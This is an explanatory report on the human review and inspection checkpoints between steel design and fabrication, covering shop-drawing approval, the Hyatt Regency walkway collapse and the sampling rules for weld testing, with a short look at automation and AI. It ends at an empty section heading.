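# Removing human checkpoints between design and fabrication: structural steel, manufacturing codes and AI

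## What checks stand between a design and a finished part?

Structural steel forms the load-bearing frame of a building or bridge, including the columns, beams and braces and the plates, bolts and welds that join them. An engineer designs the frame, a shop cuts and welds the pieces, and a crew bolts them together on site. Building codes and contracts create checkpoints, where work cannot continue, or cannot be accepted, until someone has checked it. The strictest kind is a hold point, where work stops until a named party signs. Regulated manufacturing, from boilers to aircraft, also has checkpoints, often at different stages.

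Machine tools have been able to cut metal from coded instructions since the 1950s, and AI systems can now produce some of the designs and some of the instructions. In principle, a part can therefore go from design to finished metal without anyone looking at it. To judge what is lost when that happens, we need to know what people did at the checkpoints, and the example of a single steel beam illustrates most of their work.

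### One beam, from calculation to frame

In the United States, the division of labor comes largely from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2022). AISC has published this record of the trade's customs since 1924, and the customs apply to a steel project unless the project's contract sets different terms.

A floor beam might be 18 inches deep and weigh 55 pounds per foot, a section that Michigan Tech uses in its teaching notes on steel. A 30-foot length weighs 1,650 pounds. The engineer of record works out the loads on the beam and chooses its size. This licensed engineer seals the structural documents, which means that he or she did or supervised the analysis and knows how the structure carries its loads. The engineer hands over written specifications and either drawings or a three-dimensional model. The engineer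 may also design the beam's end connections, or may leave them to others on the fabricator's side.

Besides the engineer, the building official and the owner can hold the beam back at this stage. The building official, the local officer who enforces the building code, reviews the documents before granting a permit. The permit application must include an inspection plan. On the International Code Council's model form, the *Statement of Special Inspections*, the designer lists which work an outside inspector must check. The engineer marks the documents as fit for construction, but the fabricator, the company that will make the beam, can rely on them only after the owner releases them. The design should not change after that, but owners in a hurry sometimes release an unfinished design and pay for the revisions later.

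The release lets the fabricator order steel. In the case study that Michigan Tech describes, the mill delivered the steel in two batches, about four and five weeks after the order. The mill's test reports are normally sufficient evidence that the steel matches the order. The fabricator inspects the steel visually when it arrives but tests it only if the engineer has asked for tests, which the owner pays for.

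Meanwhile a detailer, either on the fabricator's staff or at a separate firm, turns the engineer's design into shop drawings, which show each piece separately. The beam's drawing adds its exact length, the position of every hole and the size of every weld. Erection drawings show where the beam goes in the frame. Many detailers put the same information into a digital fabrication model. If the detailer notices a contradiction in the design, the fabricator must promptly tell the owner's construction representative, usually the general contractor, but the fabricator has no duty to look for one. The drawings or the model then go back to the engineer and the contractor, and the shop may not start fabrication until they approve.

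In the shop, workers and machines saw the beam to length, drill it and weld on its fittings. Some fabricators export the machine instructions straight from the model. AISC's *Model Review and Approval for Structural Steel* (2022) points out that this makes an accurate model critical, since any mistake in an approved model can go directly into the steel.

Two sets of inspectors check the work. Mike Gase, quality director at the builder Midwest Steel, gives the usual definitions in *Quality Planning for Steel Construction Inspection* (2025). Quality control is the fabricator's or erector's inspection of its own work, and quality assurance is inspection by somebody else. It is called special inspection when the building code requires an approved outside inspector. Before welding starts, the inspectors check the welder's qualification records and the written welding procedure. Afterwards they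 check the finished welds for size, position and cracks. Much of their work during welding is random observation that the shop doesn't have to wait for, so an inspector's presence does not by itself create a hold point.

An inspector may reject bad work at any time, but needs written agreement from the engineer and the contractor to approve a departure from the drawings. The engineer of record decides what would make a defective beam fit for use. In some cases, the building official can exempt a trusted shop from all outside inspection.

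On site, the erector, the company that puts up the frame, takes over the beam. Before raising the first column, the erector must have written notice that the concrete beneath is strong enough. If anyone has altered the anchor rods that tie a column to its foundation, the contractor must also confirm in writing that the engineer of record approved the change. The crew then lifts the beam and bolts it in, and inspectors check the bolting much as they checked the welds. Before other trades load the frame, the contractor checks that it is plumb, level and in line, and gives the erector either an acceptance or a list of corrections.

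Public inspectors also check the work. Under Snohomish County's *Building Code* (2014), in Washington State, builders may not continue past each inspection stage without the building official's approval, and they may not cover up work that has failed. WABO, the association of Washington's building officials, says in its handbook that the official cannot delegate these inspections to the special inspector. When the special inspections end, the agency responsible for them signs a final report listing anything it missed or left unresolved. The official will not pass the building without that report, and people may not move in until it passes.

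### Five kinds of checkpoint

The stops along the beam's path fall into five kinds.

| Kind of checkpoint | Where the beam meets it | Who can hold the work |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the design | Engineer's seal and issue for construction; building permit; owner's release | Engineer of record, building official, owner |
| Approval of the shop documents | Return of the shop drawings or fabrication model | Engineer of record, general contractor |
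| Qualification of the process | Records for welders and welding procedures; approval of shops and inspectors | Fabricator's inspector, outside inspector, building official |
| Inspection during and after the work | Steel arriving from the mill; welds and bolts; concrete and anchor rods; position of the frame; public inspections | Fabricator, erector, outside inspector, general contractor, building official |
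| Certification | Final report of special inspection; permission to occupy | Inspection agency, building official |

Despite its name, AISC's certification program for fabricating shops belongs in the third row, under qualification, because its auditors confirm that a shop has the people, equipment and procedures to do good work. They don't assess the steel for a particular project, so a certified shop can still produce a bad beam.

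### What a checkpoint does

One signature can serve several oversight functions at once, so it is hard to say what would be lost by removing it. Six of these functions matter here. The list is specific to this report. No building code contains it, and another writer might divide the functions differently.

Catching errors is the obvious one. An inspector measures a finished weld, finds it shorter than the drawing requires, and the shop repairs it.

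An independent check also depends on who does the measuring. A fabricator's own inspector may be competent but still be under pressure from a boss to ship on time. For this reason, the special inspectors WABO describes may not work for the contractor, a subcontractor or a material supplier. If the owner is also the contractor, the inspector must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the building official decides the terms of employment. This independence protects against pressure better than it protects against errors that the fabricator and inspector make for the same reason. For example, if both rely on the same incorrect drawing, the inspector will approve a beam that matches the drawing but is wrong.

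The power to stop work is a separate check from inspection, because a contractor can keep building after a fault is found. In the WABO procedure, an inspector who sees a fault first tells the contractor. If the contractor carries on, the inspector calls the building official, informs the designer and posts a notice beside the building permit. A compulsory halt has to come from the official, whose general powers, as set out by ICC, include issuing stop-work orders. The NYC Department of Buildings' *Stop Work Order* page describes orders that halt all work on a site except what is needed to make it safe, and others that halt only certain work or work in a certain area. The grounds in the department's *Stop Work Order (SWO) Issuance* guide include an expired permit and construction documents that lack signatures or essential detail.

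A licensed engineer who seals the drawings takes personal responsibility for the design. If the beam sags because the engineer chose too light a section, that engineer has to answer for it. The engineer knows this when sealing the drawings, and presumably takes more care as a result.

Refusal resembles the power to stop, but it belongs to the person who has been ordered to do the work. The clearest case on the beam's path is the written notice about the concrete that the erector receives. Federal safety rules forbid an erector to start without it, so the law supports him if he refuses a client who is pressing him to begin. A correspondent wrote to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, about how much the notice must contain. His daily concrete report put the samples at 146 percent of design strength, against a required minimum of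 75 percent. OSHA's *Notification requirements for concrete compressive strength and anchor bolt modifications* (2005) confirmed that such a report was enough. A report giving only the load that the concrete could bear would not have been, because somebody would still have had to calculate whether it was safe to build, and the erector should have that answer before work starts.

Feedback of lessons comes last and is the easiest to overlook. Erectors correct small misfits themselves by reaming a hole or grinding an edge. If a beam needs more than that, AISC expects the erector to report the error promptly to the engineer, the contractor and the fabricator. The immediate purpose is to get that beam fixed, but the report is also how the detailer learns of a mistake, such as misplaced holes, that may be repeated on forty more beams waiting in the shop.

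### Three meanings of removal

Removing a checkpoint can mean different things. It may mean deleting the check, so that no person or machine does it. WABO notes, for example, that a building official may waive special inspection for minor work, in which case that outside check does not happen.

Removing a human checkpoint may mean giving the check to a machine. Detailers used to mark galvanizing, for instance, with a note on each drawing, and the note occasionally got lost. In a digital model, the reviewer can filter for every galvanized piece at once. A person still looks at the list, but the software finds the pieces, and AISC raises the possibility of automating some of the review steps too.

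Removing a checkpoint may also mean moving it earlier or later. When a building official approves a fabricator and then drops outside inspection in its shop, some of the scrutiny moves earlier, from the individual beam to the shop that makes it. From the shop floor this looks like deletion, and the ICC form records the inspection as no longer required. A check can also move later without anyone deciding to move it. If nobody measures the holes in the shop, the erector will discover the error when the bolts do not fit, and fixing it then is expensive. Gase advises inspecting while the crew and its access equipment are still at the connection, because repairs are then safer and cheaper.

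Some checks were never formally listed as checks. A detailer who redraws an engineer's design by hand makes copying mistakes, and automatically linking the engineer's and detailer's models gets rid of them. But redrawing also meant that an experienced person read the whole design, piece by piece, and sometimes noticed that it made no sense. No rule made this reading a checkpoint, so a firm could automate it away without realizing it had removed a check.

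Any of these changes can preserve one function of human oversight while ending another. A camera that measures every hole might well catch more errors than an inspector who looks at a few, but it would not settle who is responsible for the beam or who could refuse to make it. As machines and AI systems take over the steps from design to fabrication, which functions of human oversight are lost, which survive, and which move elsewhere?

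## Who must approve the steel drawings or model before cutting starts?

Before a US fabricator cuts steel for a building, two parties, normally the engineer of record and the general contractor, must approve its shop drawings or fabrication model. This procedure comes from the AISC *Code of Standard Practice*. The International Building Code adopts parts of that document by reference, including the requirements for approval documents, so the approval is partly a legal requirement where the building code is enforced.

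This hold point also lets the engineer who designed the frame see each piece as the shop intends to make it, while most mistakes are still cheap to fix.

### From release to approval

An engineer may issue documents for construction only when the design is complete for the part of the work they cover. AISC gives public safety as the reason. The owner's release comes next and can happen without a separate decision. Unless someone notes otherwise, design documents in the bid package count as released. On a fast-track job, drawings that the owner sends to the fabricator just for ordering steel also count as released, even if the architect and mechanical engineers are still working on their designs.

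AISC says it wants a released design "frozen" because of price and schedule. Freezing presumably also helps reviewers, who can't compare shop drawings with a design that keeps changing. If the design does change, the engineer must identify each revision individually. In a digital model, that means marking the changed items or describing them in an accompanying document.

The fabricator then produces the approval documents. It has to transfer the information from the contract documents accurately and completely, and work out the detailed dimensions that make the parts fit on site. It keeps that responsibility even if an outside detailer does the work or it starts from the engineer's digital files. Using those files saves drawing work, but AISC advises the fabricator to check them as thoroughly as if it had produced them itself.

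Sometimes a party other than the fabricator supplies the fabrication documents, possibly including the numerical control files for the machines. The engineer of record must still approve them, but the fabricator is no longer responsible for their accuracy or for whether the parts fit. AISC warns that this arrangement carries significant risks. A design firm whose software produced ready-to-cut files would take on responsibility for accuracy and fit, perhaps without realizing it.

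The fabricator must report any contradiction it happens to find, but AISC also ranks the documents in case they disagree. For example, structural documents override architectural ones, and a written dimension overrides one measured off the drawing. A person applying this ranking knows there is a conflict and can report it, but a program that reads only the higher-ranking document may never detect it.

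A detailer who is unsure about the documents can formally submit a request for information (RFI). AISC recommends that each RFI contain one question, the exact location, a suggested solution and any likely effect on cost or schedule. Whoever answers signs and dates the reply. People can still discuss the question by phone, but the RFI leaves a written record. Unless marked otherwise, the reply counts as a release for construction, so even a short answer can change what gets built. A fabricator that wants to change a connection shown in the contract documents must give written notice before submitting drawings with the change, and the engineer then accepts or rejects the request.

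The finished drawings or model go to the engineer and the contractor, who have 14 calendar days to return them unless the contract allows longer. They mark each document as approved or approved subject to corrections. If they do neither, the fabricator revises and resubmits it. Their approval confirms that the fabricator has interpreted the design correctly and that the engineer has reviewed and accepted the connection details. It also allows the shop to begin fabrication.

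An engineer who approves the drawings is responsible for whether the connections are strong enough for their loads. The fabricator remains responsible for its dimensions and can't use the engineer's stamp to excuse a hole that is an inch out of place. AISC traces this division back to at least its 1927 edition, and justifies it by saying that only the design side has all the information needed to judge how a connection affects the whole structure.

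Buying steel in exact lengths does not count as fabrication, so a beam can arrive at its final length before anyone has approved its drawing.

### Who designs the connections

A connection is the set of plates, bolts and welds that carries force from one member to another. AISC requires the design side to choose one of three options for each connection.

Under Option 1, the engineer of record designs the connection completely and shows every plate, bolt, weld and dimension. The detailer only has to apply that information to the individual pieces.

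Under Option 2, an experienced detailer selects or completes the connection, typically from published tables. AISC does not intend this option for anything that requires the practice of engineering.

Under Option 3, a licensed engineer working for the fabricator designs the connection. Under Options 2 and 3, the engineer of record must supply the loads, a conceptual layout, the design method and any restrictions on the type of connection. The people who then work on the connection need the loads to do it properly.

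Option 3 also requires what AISC calls substantiating connection information, which can be hand calculations, software output or both. The fabricator first submits representative samples for every type of connection in the frame. The engineer of record confirms in writing that the samples meet the contract documents, or specifies any changes needed. The fabricator then submits the final calculations with the approval documents, cross-referenced so that a reviewer can find the calculation for a given joint. The connection engineer must also confirm in writing that the drawings or model incorporate the connection designs correctly.

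The engineer of record may ask for a seal on this work, and a sealed cover letter may be enough. AISC discourages sealing every sheet because that could make it unclear who is responsible for what.

The connection engineer's seal does not replace approval by the engineer of record. The connection engineer checks whether a joint can carry the loads shown on the drawing. He or she is entitled to rely on those loads, and AISC specifies that the work is not a peer review of the design. If the engineer of record gave a load of 20,000 pounds when the true figure was 40,000, the connection engineer could produce a faultless calculation for an inadequate joint. Only somebody who understands the whole frame is likely to notice the error, so the design side keeps the final say over connections.

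### Approving a model instead of drawings

If the parties agree, the engineer and the contractor can approve a digital model instead of drawings. AISC's 2022 guide to model approval argues that a model avoids the copying mistakes of redrawing and is easier to understand. In an ordinary joint where four beams meet a column, a reviewer working on paper has to flip between at least six documents (an erection plan and five piece drawings). The model shows all five members together, so the reviewer can see whether the heights agree and whether a stiffening plate obstructs anything. The software also records a decision for each assembly, so the shop can start on the approved ones while the detailer corrects the rest. AISC suggests that reviews may go faster and need fewer staff. The guide gives no error counts for either method, so a gain in accuracy is reasonable to expect, but the guide doesn't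 demonstrate it.

AISC does not list what a reviewer might lose, but some of its advice suggests gaps. A filter finds only what somebody has tagged. On paper, a detailer who had guessed at something would write "engineer, please verify" beside it. AISC tells teams to agree on a digital equivalent and not to assume that everything submitted for approval is fully worked out. If the detailer forgets the tag, the guess looks as finished as everything around it. When fabricators submit only part of a model, AISC suggests including the neighboring sections that the engineer has already reviewed. Models stored in the cloud need safeguards so that nobody alters a piece after its approval.

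The larger loss is that the detailer no longer checks the design independently. If the engineer's model contains the wrong beam size and the fabrication model inherits it, comparing the two won't reveal the error. AISC advises design teams to draw up checklists for confirming that the fabrication model reflects the design intent, but such a checklist assumes that the intent is correct.

A model also shows geometry much better than it shows force. Parts can fit together and still be far too weak, as they were in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City.

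### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways at the Kansas City Hyatt Regency fell into the crowded lobby. The Missouri Court of Appeals, in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), put the toll at 114 dead and at least 186 injured. Federal investigators had earlier counted 113 dead. Their report, the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), called it the most devastating structural collapse in US history by deaths and injuries.

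The walkways crossed the atrium at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. Three cross beams held up each walkway, with a steel rod near each end of every beam. Each beam was a hollow box made of two 8-inch channels welded together along their edges. The rods passed vertically through the boxes, and the beam rested on a washer and nut underneath each rod hole. In the original design, six continuous rods ran from the roof framing through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second floor.

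Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. According to the court, an engineer could leave the design of a connection to the fabricator, and the way he drew it showed whether he had. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens Steel, to design the connections between box beams and rods. But he had drawn them as if they were finished and left off load figures from his preliminary sketches, and Havens took them as complete. In AISC's present terms, Duncan intended something like Option 3, and Havens understood the drawings as Option 1. In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014), Matthew Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, concludes that either firm could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

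Havens then had trouble with fabrication and proposed replacing each continuous rod with two. One would run from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other would hang from that beam and hold up the second floor.

### What the second rod did

P is the load that one walkway puts on one rod. According to National Bureau of Standards figures, a typical fourth-floor span had a nominal weight of 16,500 pounds, and the design allowed another 24,100 pounds for people, for a total of 40,600 pounds. Each cross beam carried half of the span on either side of it, or one full span in all, and divided that load between two rods, so P was about 20,300 pounds, or 20.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds).

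With a continuous rod, each walkway rests on its own nut. The nut under the fourth-floor beam carries only the fourth-floor walkway's load, P, because the second-floor walkway's load goes into the rod lower down. With two rods, the lower rod pulls down on the fourth-floor beam with another P, so the nut under that beam must carry 2P.

| Part | One continuous rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
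| Nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |
| Rod between the roof and the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Rod between the fourth and second floors | P | P |

By the investigators' figures, the design load at one nut and the thin steel it bears against rose from 20.3 to 40.7 kips. The loads in the rods are the same in both columns, so somebody who checked only the rods would miss the increase.

The connection was too weak even as originally designed, with continuous rods. The investigators concluded that it would have had about 60 percent of the ultimate strength that the Kansas City code implied. After the change, the heaviest load on any fourth-floor connection at the time of the collapse was only 31 percent of what a properly designed connection should have withstood.

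The two percentages reflect roughly the same joint strength, about 21 kips, measured against a requirement that the design change doubled. The investigators put that heaviest load at about 21.4 kips. If that was 31 percent of the required strength, the requirement was about 69 kips. With continuous rods, the requirement would have been half as much, and 60 percent of that half is also about 21 kips.

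The crowd's weight contributed little to the collapse. From a television crew's videotape, the investigators estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways. Together they weighed about 10,000 pounds, roughly 5 percent of the crowd load the design was supposed to allow for. The walkways had been close to failing under their own weight since they were built. The investigators concluded that the original arrangement, with continuous rods, would have survived that evening, although it still broke the code. Its most heavily loaded fourth-floor connection would have carried about 10 kips.

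### How the change passed review

Havens put the two-rod arrangement into its shop drawings. According to the chronology in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, on Engineering.com, G.C.E. received 42 drawings on February 16, 1979, including the two that showed the change, and returned them with its approval stamp ten days later. The contractor and the architect also stamped the walkway drawings.

A G.C.E. technician comparing sizes and materials with the design drawings asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals, Duncan answered that the two-rod arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He was right about the load in the rods but wrong about the load on the nut.

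G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, which took concentrated loads and had no backup if one failed. Duncan did not make the check. He also did not put the parts together, mentally or in a sketch, to see what the whole joint looked like. One of the architects testified to asking the engineers whether the new arrangement was sound and being told it was. The engineers said the conversation had been about appearance, but the court did not believe them.

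Other checkpoints were no more likely to catch the error. The city had approved the plans while they still showed continuous rods. The city's design review records that the National Bureau of Standards obtained concern fire protection, and that review led to a gypsum board casing that made up about an eighth of a typical span's weight. The owner's inspection agency checked bolted connections in August 1979 and reported that it could not reach the hanging walkways. Better access would probably not have helped. Neither bad materials nor bad workmanship played a significant part in the collapse, and the steel matched the approved shop drawings, so an inspector comparing the joint with its drawing would have had to pass it.

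G.C.E. had one more chance to check the suspended bridges. In October 1979, part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid the firm to recheck the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm then reported that it had checked the bridges and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

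Later that month, the architect's log included a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of something said by the inspectors looking at the atrium connections. It isn't clear what the inspectors said. If the report was accurate, some of the least powerful people on the site had doubts about the walkway almost two years before it fell.

### The licenses

Missouri's engineering board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision. In January 1986 the board voted unanimously to revoke both men's licenses, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. It also revoked G.C.E.'s certificate to practice.

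The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988. It accepted the commission's definition of gross negligence as conscious indifference to a professional duty, and found that Duncan's conduct met that definition from the first drawings through the recheck he did not do. Gillum had testified that he could not accept responsibility for shop drawings made by people he had no authority over. The court held that under Missouri law an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaims part of it in writing, and that trade custom could not change this. The court overturned one finding, that Gillum had committed misconduct over the atrium recheck, because the board had never formally charged him with it.

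The judges also held that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because the breach of duty was complete once the defective design went into the building with their approval.

Gillum also lost his registration in Wisconsin, where the Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors accepted its surrender. His professional society was more lenient. Its board found him vicariously responsible but not grossly negligent and suspended him for three years instead of expelling him, according to an ethics column reposted in US Deadly Events' *1981 — July 17, Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*.

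### A checkpoint with nobody checking

I don't think the Hyatt case shows that human review can safely be removed. The hold point existed and three firms stamped the drawings, but nobody calculated the load on the nut. Removing the review would not have changed that joint, but a proper review might have saved it. The Missouri Court of Appeals noted that the faults in the original drawings might not have been critical if a meaningful review had followed.

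We also can't tell from the Hyatt collapse alone how often a real review catches such errors. We know about it because the review failed, and nobody writes a federal report when an engineer spots a weak connection and sends the drawing back.

The case is more informative about how a review can fail. The technician asked a good question, but it went to Duncan, who had drawn the connection and so was inclined to think it was fine. An independent engineer would at least have had to work out an answer. AISC now requires written notice of changed connections, which would have put the question in writing, but Duncan could have signed the notice as easily as he stamped the drawing. Rechtien argues that shop drawing review is often a poor time to settle major design decisions. The reviewer expects to confirm that the shop has understood the design, and may not check whether anyone has done the design.

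A three-dimensional model would have shown Duncan the assembled joint that he never sketched. It might have prompted him to think about where the second floor's weight was going, but it would not have shown a clash, because the parts fit together. Software that compared sizes and materials would have repeated the technician's check, but it might not have flagged the second rod, which had made the technician curious. To catch the error, a program would have had to recalculate the force at the nut, and it would have needed the loads that Duncan left off the drawings.

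## Who inspects structural steel in the shop, and when can outside inspection be waived?

Once the engineer and the contractor have approved the shop drawings, the shop can start cutting. The fabricator must always inspect its own work, and on most buildings an outside inspector must check it too. The local building official can waive the outside inspection for a fabricator whose quality system has passed an audit.

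Chapter N of AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* lists what both inspectors must do. HCAI's *Steel Quality Assurance (QA) and Quality Control (QC)* (2024), a draft notice from California's hospital construction regulator, reprints most of the chapter's 2022 edition. Outside inspection (quality assurance) is mandatory only if the building code, the building official, the owner or the engineer of record requires it.

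The fabricator's inspector compares the steel with the shop drawings, while the outside inspector compares it with the construction documents, which contain the engineer's design. If a detailer drew three stiffening plates where the engineer had shown four, the fabricator's inspector could pass the piece, but the outside inspector could still catch the mistake.

### What the inspectors must check

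Chapter N sorts the work into two kinds of task. Inspectors must "perform" some checks on every joint or member, and need only "observe" others at random. These are some of the main tasks:

| Stage | Task | Fabricator's or erector's inspector | Outside inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before welding | Welder's qualification records | Perform | Observe |
| Before welding | Written welding procedure is available | Perform | Perform |
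| Before welding | Fit of the parts, for most welds | Observe | Observe |
| During welding | Machine settings, preheating, speed, technique | Observe | Observe |
| After welding | Size, length and location; cracks and other visible flaws | Perform | Perform |
| After welding | Repairs | Perform | Perform |
| Before bolting | Trial tightening of sample bolts | Perform | Observe |
| During bolting | Placing and tightening of bolts | Observe | Observe |
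| After bolting | Written acceptance or rejection of each connection | Perform | Perform |

So two people look at every finished weld, but nobody has to watch any particular weld being made. Inspecting a finished weld can miss earlier mistakes. If the welder did not preheat thick steel, for example, a crack may form under the surface or after the inspector has left. Because cracks can appear late, AISC's additional rules for earthquake-resistant frames require inspectors to wait at least 48 hours after certain welds before checking one crack-prone part of a column.

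Some bolts have to be stretched to a set tension, and under the bolting rules, whether inspectors must be present during the work depends on how the crew tightens them. If the crew uses a calibrated wrench, inspectors must be there, because the finished bolt carries no sign of how far the crew tightened it. They need not be there if the crew uses bolts whose ends twist off when the bolt is tight enough, washers with bumps that flatten under load, or a paint mark across the nut and bolt that shows how far the nut has turned. Each of these methods leaves evidence that somebody can check later.

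### Replacing a full-time inspector with a task list

The 2000 to 2009 editions of the building code required a special inspector to be on site full time for the most demanding welds, according to *Is Ultrasonic Testing (UT) Required in Steel Fabrication Shops?*, an explainer by the inspection firm F&R. They didn't require ultrasonic testing of those welds. The welding code didn't require it either for buildings under ordinary static loads, as the US military's Unified Facilities Criteria noted in 2000. The 2012 edition of the building code adopted Chapter N, which dropped the full-time inspector and made ultrasonic testing compulsory for many of these welds.

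AISC made its case for the change in *Quality Time* (2010), an article in its magazine, *Modern Steel Construction*. It argued that an inspector who must be present all day is sometimes paid to watch very little, and that at busy times one inspector may not be enough. The old rule also let the inspector decide how to use the time. A list of tasks at least makes clear what somebody has to check.

A committee of the Structural Engineers Association of California objected that random observation was too weak. Its chairman wanted inspectors to perform every task that Chapter N lets them merely observe. AISC refused, saying that this would massively increase inspection and create hold points at every step of the work. It conceded that the committee's fear that special inspectors would abuse the word "observe" might have some merit. AISC required observation at least daily for earthquake-resistant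 frames. It set no frequency for other buildings, because any fixed number would be too high for some jobs and too low for others.

Modern Steel Construction reported no defect counts from either side. AISC asked fabricators and erectors to compare the draft with their own practice, and they replied that it matched what shops with a reputation for quality already did. The list is therefore realistic, but it may not be enough for a shop without that reputation.

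### Qualifying procedures, welders and inspectors

Chapter N can leave so much of the welding unobserved partly because of what happens before welding starts. The American Welding Society (AWS) publishes the *Structural Welding Code — Steel*, known as D1.1. Gase, who chairs its fabrication and inspection committees, explains that D1.1 covers how to inspect a weld and what to accept, while Chapter N sets how often to inspect.

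D1.1 first requires a written welding procedure that specifies details such as the type of steel, filler metal, joint shape, electrical settings and preheating. A fabricator can use a procedure without testing it if every element stays within limits that D1.1 lists as already proven. Otherwise, the shop must weld a sample, have it tested, often by bending or pulling pieces of it until they fail, and record the results. If the shop later changes an important setting beyond the permitted range, it must qualify the procedure again.

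The welder must pass a test too. According to Clause5's *Weld Inspection Checklist*, an unsigned online guide, a qualification covers a particular process, position and range of thickness. A welder who has qualified only on a bench may not weld overhead, because overhead welding is harder. The qualification lapses if the welder goes more than six months without using the process, so inspectors ask for continuity records as well as test results.

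D1.1 has a separate category, the welding operator, for a person who runs mechanized, automatic or robotic equipment. Operators must also qualify, so a shop that uses a robot still needs a tested procedure and a tested person. The operator's test measures the ability to run the machine much more than manual skill.

Chapter N sets a slightly higher standard for outside inspectors than for the shop's own. The fabricator can use associate welding inspectors, the most junior AWS grade, but an outside agency can use them only if a fully qualified inspector is on the premises to supervise. Bolting inspectors need documented training and experience.

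Both sides can also use D1.1's list of acceptable qualifications, which includes competence through training or experience. That provision lets a shop train someone for a narrow job, such as inspecting one type of weld on one product. Gase calls it one of the most critical and most abused requirements, and writes that the usual abuse is nominal training with no documentation. A shop's records could therefore show that every weld was inspected, even if the inspector had barely been trained.

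When an inspector rejects work, Chapter N requires the outside agency to tell the fabricator promptly. The agency must also send the fabricator its reports when it sends them to the building official, the engineer or the owner. A technician who finds a hidden flaw marks its length and depth on the steel directly above it. The shop then repairs the weld, unless the engineer of record accepts another remedy, and both inspectors must check the repair. The shop must have a system for identifying who made each weld, so it can trace a run of bad welds to one person.

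### Ultrasonic testing

A visual check cannot find a flaw in the middle of a weld, but ultrasonic testing can. A technician passes a probe over the steel and looks for echoes from cracks or gaps inside it. Chapter N requires ultrasonic testing for certain complete-joint-penetration groove welds, which fill the whole thickness of a joint so that the joint can be as strong as the steel it connects. The requirement applies if the steel is at least 5/16 inch thick and the load pulls across the weld. Fillet welds, the triangular welds in the corner between two plates, usually get only the visual check.

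The share of welds the technician tests depends on the building's risk category, a ranking by how much harm a failure would cause. The technician tests 10 percent of welds in ordinary buildings (category II) and 100 percent in categories III and IV, which include large assembly halls and hospitals.

Clause N5.5e of the 2022 edition allows an individual welder's testing rate to be cut from 100 percent to 25 percent if no more than 5 percent of that welder's tested welds are rejected, in a sample of at least 40 on the project. The engineer of record and the building official must both approve the cut. The clause rules out any cut on projects with 40 or fewer welds, and another clause forbids it for joints where repeated loading could cause fatigue cracks.

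Clause N5.5f raises a welder's testing rate from 10 percent to 100 percent if more than 5 percent of the welder's tested welds are rejected, in a sample of at least 20. The testing rate can return to 10 percent once the reject rate falls to 5 percent or less over at least 40 welds.

The idea of following each welder's record is older than Chapter N. The SAC Joint Venture, which studied steel frames after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, described a sliding scale based on individual reject rates. AISC's current earthquake rules apply similar logic to the fit of the parts before welding. Inspectors check the fit for each of a welder's first ten groove welds, move to random observation if it is good, and go back to checking every one if it gets worse.

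### How much 40 welds can reveal

Suppose that 10 percent of a welder's work is bad enough to reject, which is twice the limit. To earn the cut to 25 percent testing, the welder needs two or fewer rejects in 40 welds. If each weld independently has a 10 percent chance of rejection, the probability is the sum of the chances of getting no rejects, exactly one and exactly two:

0.9^40 + (40 × 0.1 × 0.9^39) + (780 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^38) = 0.015 + 0.066 + 0.142 = 0.223

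The 780 is the number of ways to choose two welds out of 40. So this welder qualifies for reduced testing about 22 percent of the time. The same calculation for other welders gives:

| True reject rate | Chance of two or fewer rejects in 40 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 15% | 5% |
| 20% | Under 1% |

The rule is good at stopping very bad welders, but it is often wrong about those near the limit. A welder whose true rate is exactly 5 percent deserves the reduction but fails to get it about a third of the time.

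If the 10 percent welder does qualify for reduced testing, about 10 of his next 100 welds will be bad. A technician who tests 25 of the 100 will find two or three of the bad ones on average, and the other seven or eight will go into the building. A perfect technician testing all 100 would have found all ten. The missed welds won't necessarily break, because a weld can fail inspection and still carry its load. They would also have passed a visual inspection, which can't detect a flaw that doesn't reach the surface.

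The welder's chance of qualifying could be higher than 22 percent. The clause sets only a minimum sample, so a shop that keeps counting after 40 welds gives the welder more chances to fall below the limit. Technicians also miss flaws. To pass one AWS examination for ultrasonic technicians, a candidate must find at least 87 percent of the flaws, and a candidate who finds only 87 percent is allowed very few false alarms. If the technician on this job found 87 percent of the bad welds and raised no false alarms, the welder's chance of qualifying would rise to about 31 percent.

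The assumption that the sampled welds are independent is also doubtful. When calculating the reject rate, Chapter N counts each 12 inches of a long, relatively thin weld as a separate weld, so a welder could apparently qualify with a sample taken entirely from one 40-foot seam, welded in a single good morning.

The rule for raising the testing rate can be slow to take effect. At 10 percent testing, a welder has to finish about 200 welds before a technician has tested 20. If 10 percent of the welds are bad, the 200 include about 20 bad ones, and the sample will catch about two of them on average. But there is a 39 percent chance that it will catch no more than one, which isn't enough to trigger full testing. An engineer who is worried about this can have the technician test more of each welder's work at the start of the job.

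Both rules also count rejects separately for each welder or welding operator. If three operators take shifts on one robot with wrong settings, the bad welds will be spread across three records, and each record may take longer to reach the sample size that triggers more testing.

### Trading the inspector for an audit

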